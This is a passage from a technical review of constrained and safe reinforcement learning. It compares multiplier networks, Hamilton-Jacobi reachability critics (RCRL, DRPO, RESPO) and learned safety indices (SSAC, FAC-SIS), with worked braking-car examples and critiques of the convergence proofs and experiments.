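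FAC's cost critic cannot replace $W$ either. It estimates the cost of the current policy, which is an upper bound on the lowest possible cost, but proving infeasibility requires a lower bound. If the critic is accurate, a value within the limit proves that a state is feasible, but a state with a value above the limit may still be feasible under another policy.

The network also obscures how fast the multipliers grow, which in the classical methods gives the smallest possible violation. FAC trains the network with Adam, which divides each gradient by a running estimate of its size. For a single multiplier with a steady gradient, Adam takes almost the same step whether the violation is 0.3 or 0.003. Sharing weights across states distorts the multipliers further. Zhang and colleagues describe networks that spread high penalties from hazards to nearby safe states, which a threshold may then label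 infeasible. They also describe networks that lose valid penalties when the policy changes and the training data shift to other states, so a threshold may miss states that are still hazardous.

One could train a second network to represent $W$, but the inequality would have to hold for every state and action. In a continuous space, testing sampled states could not rule out a violation between the samples.

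## Reachability constraints with a multiplier network

A positive limit on discounted cost can permit a policy that is certain to crash, as in the braking car example. FAC's Safety Gym limit of 10 would allow an agent to enter a hazard after 230 steps and stay there forever, at a discounted cost of $0.99^{230}/(1-0.99)\approx9.9$. A limit of zero rules out both cases but requires a very accurate critic, because a single violation 500 steps ahead has a discounted cost of only 0.0066, which is hard for a neural network to distinguish from zero.

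Yu and colleagues therefore constrain the worst future violation instead of the discounted total. Their method, reachability constrained reinforcement learning (RCRL), keeps FAC's multiplier network but replaces the cost critic with one from Hamilton-Jacobi reachability analysis. This branch of control theory is used to find the states from which a controller can still avoid failure.

### The safety value function

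Let $h(s)$ be a constraint function that is positive in states that break the constraint and zero or negative elsewhere. For the braking car, $h$ could be minus the distance to the obstacle. If the environment and the policy are both deterministic, each state has a single future trajectory, and the safety value function is the highest value of $h$ along it:

$$V_h^\pi(s)=\max_{t\ge0}h(s_t),\qquad V_h^*(s)=\min_\pi V_h^\pi(s).$$

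A policy keeps the agent safe forever from $s$ exactly when $V_h^\pi(s)\le0$, so the largest feasible set consists of the states with $V_h^*(s)\le0$.

For the braking car at speed $v$ and distance $x$ from the obstacle, $V_h^*=v^2/10-x$. At 20 m/s, the value is $-10$ if the obstacle is 50 m away, because the car can stop 10 m short of it. If the obstacle is 35 m away, the value is $+5$, because the car would need another 5 m to stop. The sign of the safety value function therefore shows whether the car can stop in time, and its magnitude gives the spare or missing distance in metres.

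The name comes from the Hamilton-Jacobi equation, a partial differential equation that the value function satisfies in continuous time. The classical theory also allows for disturbances such as wind. It treats them as an opponent trying to force a failure, and counts a state as safe only if the controller can avoid failure whatever the opponent does. The standard method solves the equation on a grid of states, which quickly becomes too large as the number of dimensions grows. A grid with 100 points along each of six axes has $10^{12}$ points. *Hamilton-Jacobi Reachability in Reinforcement Learning* (Ganai, Gao and Herbert, 2024) reports that practical uses of the grid method have stopped at about six dimensions.

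Reinforcement learning offers a way round the grid, because the safety value function satisfies a Bellman equation. The worst value on a trajectory is either the value now or the worst value from the next state $s'$ onwards:

$$V_h^\pi(s)=\max\{h(s),\,V_h^\pi(s')\},\qquad V_h^*(s)=\max\{h(s),\,\min_a V_h^*(s')\}.$$

The second equation describes the safest possible policy, which ignores reward. Yu and colleagues use the first, which holds for any policy, because their agent should take the safest action only when it has to.

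### Why learning needs a discount factor

A critic could learn $V_h^\pi$ by repeatedly replacing its estimate at each state with the right-hand side of the Bellman equation, but without discounting it may converge to the wrong value. For example, if a harmless state with $h=-1$ always leads back to itself, the equation becomes $V=\max\{-1,V\}$, which every number from $-1$ upwards satisfies. An estimate that starts at 5 therefore stays at 5, although the correct value is $-1$.

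*A Minimum Discounted Reward Hamilton-Jacobi Formulation for Computing Reachable Sets* (Akametalu, Ghosh and colleagues, 2018) points out that the same thing can happen across the whole state space, so the undiscounted procedure has to start from the constraint function. A critic that starts from random weights and follows a changing policy cannot meet that condition. In ordinary reinforcement learning, discounting solves this problem by making each update a contraction, which multiplies the largest error by at most $\gamma$ from any starting point.

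Discounting $h$ directly does not work, because shrinking a negative number towards zero makes a safe future look less safe. Akametalu and colleagues first shift $h$ so that it is never negative. If $h$ lies between $-H$ and $H$, and positive values mark violations, their value function is

$$Z(s)=-H+\max_t\gamma^t\big(h(s_t)+H\big)$$

for a single trajectory. They tested it on a double integrator, a point that moves along a line under a bounded force. Starting the computation from zero everywhere gave the same solution as their usual starting point, to within 0.0003.

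Fisac and colleagues proposed another version in 2019, which later work has adopted widely. For a fixed policy, *λ-Reachability* (2026), a paper on the safety of humanoid robots, gives it as

$$V(s)=(1-\gamma)\,h(s)+\gamma\max\{h(s),V(s')\},$$

and interprets $\gamma$ as the probability that the episode continues. Changing $V(s')$ by some amount changes the right-hand side by at most $\gamma$ times that amount, so the update is a contraction. As $\gamma$ approaches 1, the solution approaches the undiscounted safety value.

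Discounting also helps the policy improve. Suppose an agent can move between two safe rooms or leave either one for a permanent hazard, and its current policy leaves from both. Under this policy, moving to the other room only delays the hazard, so without discounting it has the same worst future value as leaving at once. Discounting makes the delay look slightly better, and once the policy chooses to move rather than leave in both rooms, the agent never reaches the hazard.

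However, discounting makes states look safer than they are. If $h$ is $-1$ for the next $k$ steps and $+1$ from then on, both discounted versions (with $H=1$) give a value of $2\gamma^k-1$. At $\gamma=0.99$ this is negative for every $k$ above 68, so a state that is sure to violate the constraint 69 steps later looks safe.

The error can be large for the braking car. At 20 m/s and 35 m from the obstacle, the car's true safety value is $+5$. If the policy acts 100 times a second and $\gamma=0.99$, the value under Fisac and colleagues' equation is about $-20$, even with full braking. Raising $\gamma$ to 0.999 brings the value just above zero. In principle, the cost value function with a limit of zero does not have this flaw.

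Akametalu and colleagues correct for the error by moving the threshold. If the worst moment comes within $T$ steps, every state with $Z(s)<-H(1-\gamma^T)$ is safe. In their double-integrator test, a 2-second horizon with discount rates of 0.1 and 0.2 per second gives thresholds of $-0.18H$ and $-0.33H$. A weaker discount therefore gives a tighter estimate of the safe set.

Work in 2026 still relied on discounting. Rao and colleagues adopt Fisac and colleagues' discount for problems with disturbances, and *Hamilton-Jacobi Reachability-Based Safe Reinforcement Learning for Emergency Collision Avoidance* (2026) proves the contraction property for its own discounted operator. *Reachability-Preserving Bellman Operator for the Discounted Reach-Cost Value Function* (2026) addresses the distortion. It argues that earlier discounted formulations either changed the meaning of the reachable set or lacked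 a matching Bellman equation, and it proposes an operator meant to avoid both problems. In its numerical experiments, the boundary at zero aligned with the Hamilton-Jacobi solution.

### Other ways to summarise an infinite future

Yang and colleagues use the term feasibility function for a function of the state that is zero or less exactly on a feasible region. Some feasibility functions, including safety indices and control barrier functions, describe a region that the agent can always stay inside. Others summarise a policy's whole future in one number. The cost value function and the safety value function do this, as does the constraint decay function

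$$F^\pi(s)=\gamma^N,$$

where $N$ is the number of steps until the first violation. It equals 1 during a violation and 0 if no violation ever comes. With $c(s)=1$ in unsafe states and 0 elsewhere, it satisfies

$$F^\pi(s)=c(s)+\big(1-c(s)\big)\,\gamma F^\pi(s').$$

To see how these functions differ, suppose $h$ takes the values $-3,-1,2,-1,1$ and then stays at $-2$, so the agent breaks the constraint twice. The table compares this trajectory with four alternatives, using $\gamma=0.9$ for every column except the safety value, which is undiscounted.

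| Trajectory | Cost value, 1 per violation | Cost value, by size of violation | Safety value | Constraint decay |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 1.47 | 2.28 | 2 | 0.81 |
| First violation shrinks from 2 to 1.5 | 1.47 | 1.87 | 1.5 | 0.81 |
| Second violation disappears | 0.81 | 1.62 | 2 | 0.81 |
| Both violations come one step later | 1.32 | 2.05 | 2 | 0.73 |
| No violation, closest approach −0.5 | 0 | 0 | −0.5 | 0 |

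The safety value depends only on the worst violation, so the second one doesn't affect it. It is also the only function in the table that gives the margin on a safe trajectory. Yang and colleagues consider it better suited than the cost value function to continuous quantities such as distance, because the cost value function usually uses a yes-or-no signal.

They also warn that learning any of these functions with a neural network weakens the guarantee. Because of approximation errors, the policy can sometimes leave the learned region, whereas it would never leave the region defined by the exact function.

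### Reachability constrained reinforcement learning

RCRL gives the agent different goals in feasible and infeasible states. With $\mathcal F$ for the largest feasible set, the problem is

$$\max_\pi\ \mathbb{E}_{s\sim\rho}\Big[V^\pi(s)\,\mathbf 1_{s\in\mathcal F}-V_h^\pi(s)\,\mathbf 1_{s\notin\mathcal F}\Big]\quad\text{subject to}\quad V_h^\pi(s)\le0\ \text{ for every start state } s\in\mathcal F,$$

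where $\mathbf 1$ equals 1 if its condition holds and 0 otherwise. From a feasible start, the agent maximises reward without ever breaking the constraint. From an infeasible start, it ignores reward and keeps the worst violation as small as it can.

An algorithm cannot use this objective directly, because it does not know $\mathcal F$ in advance. Yu and colleagues replace it with a surrogate Lagrangian,

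$$\hat L(\pi,\lambda)=\mathbb{E}_{s\sim\rho}\big[-V^\pi(s)+\lambda(s)\,V_h^\pi(s)\big],\qquad 0\le\lambda(s)\le\lambda_{\max},$$

which the policy minimises and the multiplier maximises. In an infeasible state $V_h^\pi(s)$ is positive under every policy, so the best multiplier is the cap $\lambda_{\max}$. Dividing the expression by $\lambda_{\max}$ leaves $-V^\pi(s)/\lambda_{\max}+V_h^\pi(s)$, and the reward term disappears as the cap goes to infinity. The multiplier thus switches the objective from reward to safety without being told which states are infeasible.

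Their Proposition 4.2 makes this limit precise, assuming the surrogate and the original problem each have a unique solution. The proof optimises feasible and infeasible start states separately because the policy chooses its action in each state independently. That independence does not justify the separation in general, since trajectories from different starts can pass through the same states. The separation still works here at a safe solution, because trajectories from feasible starts never leave the largest feasible set, and a trajectory that enters the set from outside meets no further violations. The result covers only the limit, so it does not rule out the violations that a fixed cap can leave in feasible states.

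The same property removes two problems that affected FAC with a positive limit. If a trajectory never breaks the constraint, neither does any later part of it, so the constraints from different start states cannot conflict. They only rule out actions that lead out of the largest feasible set, and a single policy can be best from every feasible start state. The problem in the ramp example cannot occur either, because it required a positive limit on cost.

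The algorithm follows FAC closely, but uses a safety critic $Q_h$ in place of FAC's excess cost $Q_c-d$ when updating the policy and the multiplier network. The critic learns from the discounted target of Fisac and colleagues.

### What the convergence theorem covers

The convergence proof needs three learning rates that shrink at different speeds. The critics learn fastest, the policy more slowly and the multiplier most slowly. For example, the rates at update $k$ could be $k^{-0.6}$, $k^{-0.8}$ and $k^{-1}$. Each rate sums to infinity, so learning doesn't stop too early, and its squares have a finite sum, so the effect of random errors fades. The ratio of each rate to the next faster one tends to zero, so the critics eventually behave as if the policy were fixed, and the policy as if the multiplier were fixed.

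Theorem 5.5 states that under these conditions the policy converges, with probability 1, to a locally optimal policy of the RCRL problem. It assumes finitely many states and actions, bounded rewards and constraint values, at least one policy that is safe from every feasible start, and smooth function approximators. The proof shows that the critics converge first, then the policy, then the multiplier's weights, and that the end point is a local saddle point of the Lagrangian.

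The proof does not fully support the theorem as stated. It differentiates with respect to the action, which requires continuous actions, but the theorem assumes a finite set of actions. It also treats the limit of the safety critic as the true safety value, although the discounted update converges to the discounted value. As the car example shows, a constraint violation may be unavoidable even from a state with a negative discounted value.

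The final step applies a theorem about saddle points over all nonnegative multipliers, but the algorithm searches only over the weights of one network. If the network cannot raise $\lambda$ in one state without raising it in others, the weights can converge while some feasible state still violates the constraint. The theorem is therefore most convincing when every state has its own multiplier.

In an appendix, Yu and colleagues discuss some differences between the theorem and their deep learning version. The experiments use continuous states and actions, for which the theorem gives no guarantee. The smoothness of a deep network is generally unknown, so the researchers clip the gradients to keep the weights within bounds. Because training is finite, the learning rates cannot sum to infinity.

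The published learning rates also depart from the theorem, which requires the ratio of the policy's rate to the critic's, and of the multiplier's rate to the policy's, to tend to zero. In the version that learns from stored experience, the critic's rate falls from $10^{-4}$ to $10^{-6}$ and the policy's from $2\times10^{-5}$ to $10^{-6}$, so the two end up equal, although updating the policy only once every four iterations still slows it down. In the version that learns from fresh experience, the critic and the policy share one rate throughout, and the multiplier's rate stays at a third of it.

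### Testing RCRL

Yu and colleagues checked their safety critic against the known feasible set of a double integrator. The position $x_1$ and velocity $x_2$ must both stay between $-5$ and 5, and the agent chooses an acceleration between $-0.5$ and 0.5.

One boundary of the largest feasible set follows from the stopping distance. If the point moves to the right at velocity $x_2>0$, braking at 0.5 takes a distance of $x_2^2/(2\times0.5)=x_2^2$. To stop before position 5, it needs

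$$x_1+x_2^2\le5.$$

Since $x_1$ is at least $-5$, no velocity above $\sqrt{10}\approx3.16$ is feasible, although the constraint allows velocities up to 5. By symmetry, the condition for movement to the left is $-x_1+x_2^2\le5$. Together the two conditions leave a feasible area of about 42 out of the 100 units that the constraint allows, so more than half of the states that satisfy the constraint inevitably lead to a violation.

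The region that RCRL learned closely matched a numerical solution from a standard reachability toolbox, while a planning method with a control barrier function found a smaller region. The close match is good evidence that the safety critic can learn a feasible set, but the system has only two dimensions and a simple boundary. The test covered only the critic's values, not the multipliers, so it does not show whether large multipliers identify infeasible states.

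The second experiment used a simulated quadrotor that moves in a vertical plane. Its task was to follow a circle of radius 1 centred at a height of 1 while staying between heights of 0.5 and 1.5. The top and bottom of the circle lie outside these limits, so following it exactly would violate the constraint. RCRL learned to follow the circle where the limits allowed, without violations. A scalar Lagrangian method and a fixed penalty both earned more reward but violated the limits.

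Two other baselines used hand-designed safety functions, a control barrier function and a safety index. The quadrotor violated no constraints with the barrier function but moved only horizontally, and with the safety index it flew above the upper limit. The scores are averages over five training runs, with test flights starting from four positions where hovering was safe.

In Safety Gym, RCRL had the lowest violation rates, and its return was similar to or higher than that of the constrained baselines. One of the tasks had 112 sensor readings and 12 action dimensions, far too many for a grid.

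The comparison with the scalar Lagrangian method does not isolate the effect of the multiplier network, because RCRL also constrained the safety value instead of the expected cost. In the quadrotor task, the scalar's learning rate was also 500 times the network's initial rate. The comparison with the hand-designed functions has fewer confounds, because those methods used the same base algorithm as RCRL and, at least in Safety Gym, also used a multiplier network. This comparison supports learning the safety function over choosing its parameters by hand, although better parameters might have narrowed the difference.

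Yu and colleagues acknowledge that RCRL breaks the constraint more often early in training, because it explores the edge of the feasible set instead of staying well inside it. Their guarantee concerns the policy after convergence, so a robot that learns on real hardware would have to survive the violations before that point.

### Allowing for errors in a learned model

An agent can avoid some of those early violations by practising in a learned model of its environment, but the model may predict that a dangerous action is safe. Yu, Zou and colleagues (2022), who include some of the same researchers, addressed this problem with distributional reachability policy optimization (DRPO) in *Safe Model-Based Reinforcement Learning with an Uncertainty-Aware Reachability Certificate*.

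DRPO trains several models of the environment and picks one at random for each predicted step, so the same action can lead to different predicted futures. Its safety critic outputs a mean $\mu(s,a)$ and a standard deviation $\sigma(s,a)$ for the worst violation ahead, and the constraint is

$$\mu(s,a)+z\,\sigma(s,a)\le0.$$

For a normal distribution, $z=2$ keeps about 97.7% of the predicted outcomes safe, and $z=1$ about 84.1%. Yu, Zou and colleagues used $z=2$ for pole balancing and quadrotor flight, and $z=1$ for Safety Gym. As the models improve, their predictions agree more closely, so $\sigma$ shrinks and the agent can act more freely.

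The worst value of a trajectory need not follow a normal distribution, and rare accidents can make the rule fail. Suppose the worst value is $+1$ with probability 3% and $-1$ otherwise. The mean is $-0.94$ and the standard deviation is 0.34, so the rule with $z=2$ gives $-0.26$ and accepts the action. The action's 3% risk exceeds the 2.3% that the rule should allow. Yu, Zou and colleagues note that a normal distribution may be a coarse approximation.

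DRPO also trains a second policy, the shield, whose only objective is to minimise this pessimistic estimate of the worst violation. During training, the shield's action replaces the main policy's action whenever the estimate for the main policy's action is above zero. During evaluation, the agent tries mixtures of the two actions in steps of one tenth and looks for a safe one close to the main policy's choice.

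The multiplier is a network, $\lambda(s)$, with values between 0 and $\lambda_{\max}$. The surrogate Lagrangian has the same form as RCRL's, but it constrains a different quantity, which measures what happens if the agent takes the main policy's action once and then follows the shield. The main policy can therefore affect the constraint at $s$ only through its action at $s$, so $\lambda(s)$ is the right multiplier for that action. In FAC, the cost from $s$ also depends on the main policy's later actions.

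The experiments covered pole balancing, the quadrotor and two Safety Gym tasks, with five runs each. In every task, DRPO had fewer violations during training than all seven baselines, including the earlier RCRL algorithm, and its returns were comparable. Much of this advantage may have come from the learned model, because the other two model-based methods also had fewer violations than the model-free ones, even though one of them did not account for safety.

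### Noisy environments and recovery from violations

RCRL assumes that each state and policy lead to a single trajectory. In a noisy environment, even the safest policy may have a small chance of breaking the constraint from almost anywhere, and requiring zero risk would then make nearly every state infeasible. *Iterative Reachability Estimation for Safe Reinforcement Learning* (Ganai, Gong and colleagues, 2023) replaces the yes-or-no question of whether a policy will break the constraint with the probability that it will. The method is called RESPO (reachability estimation for safe policy optimization).

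They also object to using the safety value function as a training signal. Suppose an agent starts 2 m inside a hazard, where $h=2$. Its worst violation is at least 2 whatever it does, so the safety value of this state is the same whether the agent leaves at once or stays forever. Discounting doesn't help, because $\max\{2,V(s')\}$ equals 2 in both cases. RCRL therefore gives the agent no reason to leave. The agent can also accumulate any number of smaller violations after the worst one, as the third row of the trajectory table shows.

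RESPO uses the discounted sum of costs as its safety critic, with larger costs for more serious violations. A further network $p(s)$ estimates the probability that even the safest policy breaks the constraint at some point after $s$. It learns from the target

$$p(s)\leftarrow\max\{\mathbf 1_{h(s)>0},\ \gamma\,p(s')\}.$$

In a deterministic environment, this recursion gives $\gamma^N$, the same as the constraint decay function. Discounting distorts it in the same direction as it distorts the safety value function. With $\gamma=0.99$, a violation that is certain to occur 230 steps ahead gives $p=0.1$ instead of 1.

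The full objective, which the policy minimises and the multiplier maximises, is

$$\mathbb{E}_{s\sim\rho}\Big[\big(1-p(s)\big)\big(-V^\pi(s)+\lambda V_c^\pi(s)\big)+p(s)\,V_c^\pi(s)\Big].$$

Ganai and colleagues write $\lambda$ without a state argument, which makes it a scalar. But the price of cost relative to reward still varies by state. Dividing the expression for one state by $1-p(s)$ gives a reward weight of 1 and a cost weight of

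$$\lambda+\frac{p(s)}{1-p(s)}.$$

The weight on safety is $\lambda$ when $p=0$, $\lambda+1$ when $p=0.5$, and $\lambda+99$ when $p=0.99$. As $p$ approaches 1, the weight goes to infinity and the agent attends only to safety. FAC and RCRL use one function $\lambda(s)$ both to set the weight in feasible states and to mark infeasible states, where it grows. RESPO learns infeasibility directly from violations, so a large weight in a feasible state does not mark it as infeasible.

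Like any multiplier with a cost limit of zero, the scalar part can rise but never fall. In a noisy environment where some risk always remains, it keeps rising until training stops or it reaches its upper bound. An experiment with the learning rates points to this problem. The theory requires four learning rates, with $p$ learning more slowly than the policy but faster than the multiplier. When Ganai and colleagues slowed $p$ down, the agent became too cautious and earned little reward. They suggest that the multiplier may have grown very large before $p$ settled. Speeding $p$ up also reduced reward, because $p$ then tracked the failures of the current policy instead of those of the safest policy.

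They proved convergence to a locally optimal policy for finite decision processes, much as Yu and colleagues did. They also proved that, in deterministic environments and with a discount factor close enough to 1, an agent in an infeasible state returns to the feasible set whenever some policy can get it there in finite time.

In six simulated tasks, RESPO generally earned the most reward of the constrained methods while keeping violations low. RCRL earned slightly more in Safety Gym's Point-Button task but had more than three times as many violations. FAC, with its cost limit set to zero, had few violations and low reward. RCRL did much worse in these tests than in its own paper, probably in part because the new tests included randomness, which RCRL was not designed for.

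Two comparisons help explain RESPO's results. Adding $p(s)$ to RCRL but keeping the safety value function led to very high costs, which supports the criticism of the training signal. Using the cost value function with a zero limit and a scalar multiplier, but without $p(s)$, led to few violations but almost no reward. Varying the penalty by state therefore did matter in these tasks, although RESPO did this with an estimate of risk instead of a multiplier network. Multiplier networks are still used, for example in Zhang and colleagues' 2026 augmented Lagrangian method.

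## Learning safety certificates together with multipliers

RCRL and RESPO constrain a summary of the agent's whole future. A critic has to learn this summary through discounted updates, which distort it. A safety certificate replaces the summary with a condition on the next step. The certificate is an energy-like function of the state, low in safe states and high in dangerous ones. If the energy starts at or below zero and the agent always keeps it there, the agent stays safe. The condition applies to each state separately, so a multiplier network is a natural way to enforce it.

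### From the whole future to the next step

A safety index, which Liu and Tomizuka proposed in 2014, is a certificate $\phi$ with the condition

$$\phi(s')\le\max\{\phi(s)-\eta,\,0\}.$$

If $\phi(s)$ is zero or less, the next value must be too. If $\phi(s)$ is positive, it must fall by at least $\eta\ge0$ at each step until it reaches zero. The index $\phi$ is valid if every state has at least one action that meets this condition. An agent that starts with $\phi\le0$ and always picks such an action therefore keeps $\phi\le0$ at every later step.

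A control barrier function $B$ is positive wherever the agent breaks the constraint, and its condition is

$$B(s')\le B(s)-\alpha\big(B(s)\big),$$

where $\alpha$ is an increasing function with $|\alpha(z)|\le|z|$. With $\alpha(z)=0.1z$, the value can rise from $-10$ to $-9$ at most in one step, whereas a safety index may go from $-10$ straight to 0. In braking simulations by Yang and colleagues, the car slowed down well before the boundary of the safe set under a barrier function, but only on reaching it under a safety index.

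The constraint function $h$ usually cannot be used as the certificate. For the braking car, $h$ is minus the distance to the obstacle. Braking changes the speed at the next step, but the current speed already determines the distance at that step. When $h$ is about to reach zero, no action can prevent it from doing so, so the certificate has to take speed into account.

### Computing an index for an approaching obstacle

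The safety index in most of this work has the form

$$\phi=\sigma-(-h)^n+k\,\dot h,$$

where $\dot h$ is the rate of change of $h$. The margin $\sigma$ keeps the agent some way from the limit, the exponent $n$ sets the shape of the boundary, and $k$ sets how much speed counts. For an obstacle at distance $d$, approached at speed $v$, the index is $\sigma-d^n+kv$. If the agent must keep a minimum distance $d_{\min}$, one adds $d_{\min}^n$. The safe set then consists of the states where both $\phi$ and the original constraint function are zero or less, because a robot that is moving away quickly can have a negative index while it is still too close.

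When the car brakes at a rate $b$, the index changes at the rate $n\,d^{n-1}v-kb$. To keep it from rising, the car needs

$$b\ \ge\ \frac{n\,d^{n-1}\,v}{k}.$$

Take $n=1$ and $\sigma=0$, and suppose the car is at the boundary $\phi=0$ at 20 m/s. Its brakes can deliver 5 m/s², as before.

| $k$ (s) | Distance at the boundary (m) | Braking needed (m/s²) | Result of full braking |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 20 | 20 | Hits the obstacle at 14 m/s |
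| 2 | 40 | 10 | Just stops in time, but $\phi$ rises to 10 on the way |
| 4 | 80 | 5 | Stops 40 m short, and $\phi$ never exceeds zero |

With $k=1$, the index is zero in a state from which a crash is certain. With $k=2$, the car can avoid a crash from every state with $\phi\le0$ at speeds up to 20 m/s, but the index is still invalid because the car cannot brake hard enough to meet the condition. The proof of safety therefore no longer applies when the index is invalid, although an accident does not always follow.

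Zhao, He and colleagues (2024), in *Implicit Safe Set Algorithm for Provably Safe Reinforcement Learning*, turn this calculation into a design rule for robots moving on a plane:

$$\frac{n\,(\sigma+d_{\min}^n+k\,v_{\max})^{(n-1)/n}}{k}\ \le\ \frac{b_{\max}}{v_{\max}},$$

where $v_{\max}$ is the highest closing speed and $b_{\max}$ the strongest braking. For the car with $n=1$, the rule gives $k\ge20/5=4$, as in the table. They prove that an index that satisfies the rule always leaves the robot a safe action. The proof assumes that the robot can produce any acceleration and turning rate within its limits, that time steps are negligibly short, and that at most one obstacle is critical at a time. A later part of the paper extends the theory to longer time steps.

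Under the rule, a larger margin can also make an index invalid. If $n>1$, raising $\sigma$ moves the boundary to greater distances, where $d^n$ changes faster, so the robot has to brake harder to compensate.

### Safe set actor-critic

Ma, Liu and colleagues (2021), in *Learn Zero-Constraint-Violation Policy in Model-Free Constrained Reinforcement Learning*, combined a safety index with the multiplier network from FAC. They argue that a cost of 1 per violation teaches the agent about danger only after the fact, and that the lesson fades once a policy becomes safe and stops incurring costs. An index, by contrast, changes on safe trajectories too. Their algorithm, safe set actor-critic (SSAC), measures how far an action breaks the energy condition by the excess

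$$e_\phi(s,a)=\phi(s')-\max\{\phi(s)-\eta,\,0\},$$

which is zero or less if the action meets the condition. It then looks for a saddle point of

$$\mathbb{E}_s\big[\lambda(s)\,e_\phi(s,a)-V^\pi(s)\big].$$

The agent does not know in advance how an action will change $\phi$, so an ordinary cost critic with a discount factor of zero learns to predict the excess from stored transitions. The agent can compute the critic's training target from measured distances and speeds, so errors do not build up from one prediction to the next. Ma, Liu and colleagues chose the parameters of SSAC's index by an earlier version of the design rule instead of learning them.

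Looking only one step ahead also removes FAC's problem of applying the wrong multiplier, because the constraint at $s$ depends only on the action taken at $s$. However, the policy is stochastic and the Lagrangian still averages the constraint over its actions, so an action that violates the condition by 0.1 can be offset by an equally likely one that meets it with 0.1 to spare.

A diverging multiplier also means something different in SSAC. It indicates a state where the index is invalid, and the multiplier can stay finite in a state where a crash is certain. Suppose the braking car has the valid index with $k=4$ and is 20 m from the obstacle at 15 m/s. It needs 22.5 m to stop, so it will crash. The index is 40, and with $\eta=0$ the car meets the condition as long as the index doesn't rise, which at first takes braking of only 3.75 m/s². The constraint can be satisfied, so the multiplier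 need not diverge, although the state is infeasible in the sense of the earlier sections. A car that braked only as hard as the condition requires would hit the obstacle at 10 m/s, compared with 5 m/s under full braking.

Ma, Liu and colleagues tested SSAC on four Safety Gym tasks with five training runs each. SSAC had no violations after converging, while CPO and the two scalar Lagrangian methods, all with a cost limit of zero, continued to violate the constraints at a low rate. SSAC earned less reward than some of these baselines, which sometimes cut straight across hazards. SSAC earned about as much reward as the implicit safe set algorithm of Zhao and colleagues, which corrects unsafe actions one at a time, and it learned faster.

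The comparison with the baselines does not show what the multiplier network contributed, because SSAC also had an index that accounted for distance and closing speed, while the baselines had only a yes-or-no cost. A baseline with a scalar multiplier on the average energy violation would have separated the effect of the network from that of the index.

In a second test, the policy drove a car at a simulated road junction. Each nearby vehicle added four collision constraints, and the network produced a separate multiplier for each constraint. The trained policy ran on a real vehicle controller connected to the simulator. About 0.5% of training steps still incurred a cost, which Ma, Liu and colleagues attribute to simulated vehicles that occasionally drove into the car after it had stopped. When the team added noise to the measurements, with standard deviations of up to 0.2 m and 0.2 m/s for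 the other vehicles, the energy condition varied more from step to step, but its largest value stayed at zero.

The paper includes a convergence proof similar to the later one for RCRL. As printed, one of its assumptions has the policy learning more slowly than the multiplier, but the text describes the policy as learning faster, and the proof relies on this.

### Learning the index and the policy together

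SSAC needs a valid index from the start, and choosing one by the design rule requires knowing the limits on speed and braking. In *Joint Synthesis of Safety Certificate and Safe Control Policy*, Ma, Liu and colleagues (2021) let the algorithm adjust $\sigma$, $n$ and $k$ during training. They call the method FAC-SIS, for feasible actor-critic with safety index synthesis. It measures how far an index is from being valid by the loss

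$$J(\phi)=\mathbb{E}_s\big[\max\{e_\phi(s,a),\,0\}\big],$$

where $e_\phi$ is the same excess as in SSAC and the agent follows the best policy for that index. If the index is valid, this policy meets the energy condition everywhere and the loss is zero. If some states offer no safe action, the loss is positive, and the parameters should change.

In practice, FAC-SIS adjusts the index through the same Lagrangian that trains the policy and the multipliers. The problem becomes

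$$\min_\phi\,\max_\lambda\,\min_\pi\ \mathbb{E}_s\big[\lambda(s)\,e_\phi(s,a)-V^\pi(s)\big],$$

and the gradient for the index parameters is $\lambda(s)$ times the gradient of the excess at $s$. States with a multiplier of zero have no effect on the index, and those with the largest multipliers have the most.

Ma, Liu and colleagues justify this shortcut with complementary slackness. The product of the multiplier and the constraint is zero where a safe action exists, and the multiplier rises to its cap $\lambda_{\max}$ where none exists. If the cap exceeds every finite optimal multiplier, the Lagrangian at the best policy and multipliers equals $\lambda_{\max}J(\phi)$ minus the expected return, which they treat as a constant.

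That last step is wrong in general, because the best policy depends on the index. As in the two-state example, loosening a tight constraint lets the agent earn more reward, so the Lagrangian falls even if $J$ is already zero. The update in FAC-SIS therefore makes even a valid index more permissive wherever the index reduces reward. The large cap counteracts this once states begin to lose their last safe action, but the two losses do not have the same minimum.

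The convergence theorem orders the updates by speed: the policy learns fastest, then the multipliers, then the index. It assumes that

- the learning rates meet the same conditions as in the RCRL proof;
- states and actions come from closed and bounded sets;
- the networks are smooth in a suitable sense and the algorithm clips their gradients;
- the critics have already converged.

Under these assumptions, the index parameters converge with probability 1 to a local optimum. A local optimum may still have a positive loss, so the theorem does not guarantee a valid certificate, contrary to the claim in the paper's abstract.

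The experiments also depart from the assumed order. The policy updates every 3 steps, the multipliers every 12 and the index every 24. Dividing the final learning rates by these intervals gives about $3.3\times10^{-7}$ for the policy, $4.2\times10^{-7}$ for the multipliers and $0.4\times10^{-7}$ for the index. By the end of training, the multipliers are therefore changing at least as fast as the policy.

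### Results of joint synthesis

FAC-SIS was the only method tested that reached zero violations in all six Safety Gym environments. FAC with the distance alone as its index had the worst safety record, and FAC with a handcrafted index failed in environments with larger obstacles. FAC-SIS earned somewhat less reward than the other methods in the goal-reaching tasks and about as much in the pushing tasks.

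Ma, Liu and colleagues also compared the indices in a simpler environment with one goal and one circular hazard. They simulated 100 trajectories for each index and counted those that reached a state where no action could meet the energy condition.

| Index | $k$ | $\sigma$ | $n$ | Trajectories with an infeasible state (%) | Average tracking error |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Distance only | 0 | 0 | 1 | 100 | – |
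| Handcrafted | 1 | 0.3 | 2 | 30 | 3.528 |
| Learned by FAC-SIS | 0.782 | 0.096 | 1.149 | 1 | 3.378 |
| From the design rule | 1 | 0.04 | 2 | 0 | 3.456 |

An index from before the synthesis had an infeasibility rate of 15%, so learning removed most of the infeasibility. The handcrafted index and the design-rule index differ only in $\sigma$, and the one with the larger margin fails, as the design rule predicts for $n=2$.

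Agents entered the hazard in every trajectory with the distance-only index and in none with the others. The handcrafted index was invalid in 30% of trajectories but caused no violations of the real constraint in this test.

The learned index also gave slightly better tracking than the one from the design rule, although Ma, Liu and colleagues had not aimed to improve performance. They suggest that the learned index could be less conservative because it needs to be valid only in the states the agent visited. The Lagrangian's pressure towards permissive indices may also have contributed.

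### How much of the largest feasible set remains

The safe set of a valid certificate lies inside the largest feasible set and often covers only part of it. The table gives this coverage for the braking car, over speeds up to 20 m/s and distances up to 100 m, with $\sigma=0$ and, for each $n$, the smallest $k$ that keeps the car inside the safe set.

| $n$ | Smallest $k$ | Distance required at 10 m/s (m) | Distance required at 20 m/s (m) | Share of the largest feasible set |
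|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0.316 | 10 | 40 | 100% |
| 1 | 4 | 40 | 80 | 69% |
| 2 | 1,280 | 113 | 160 | 15% |

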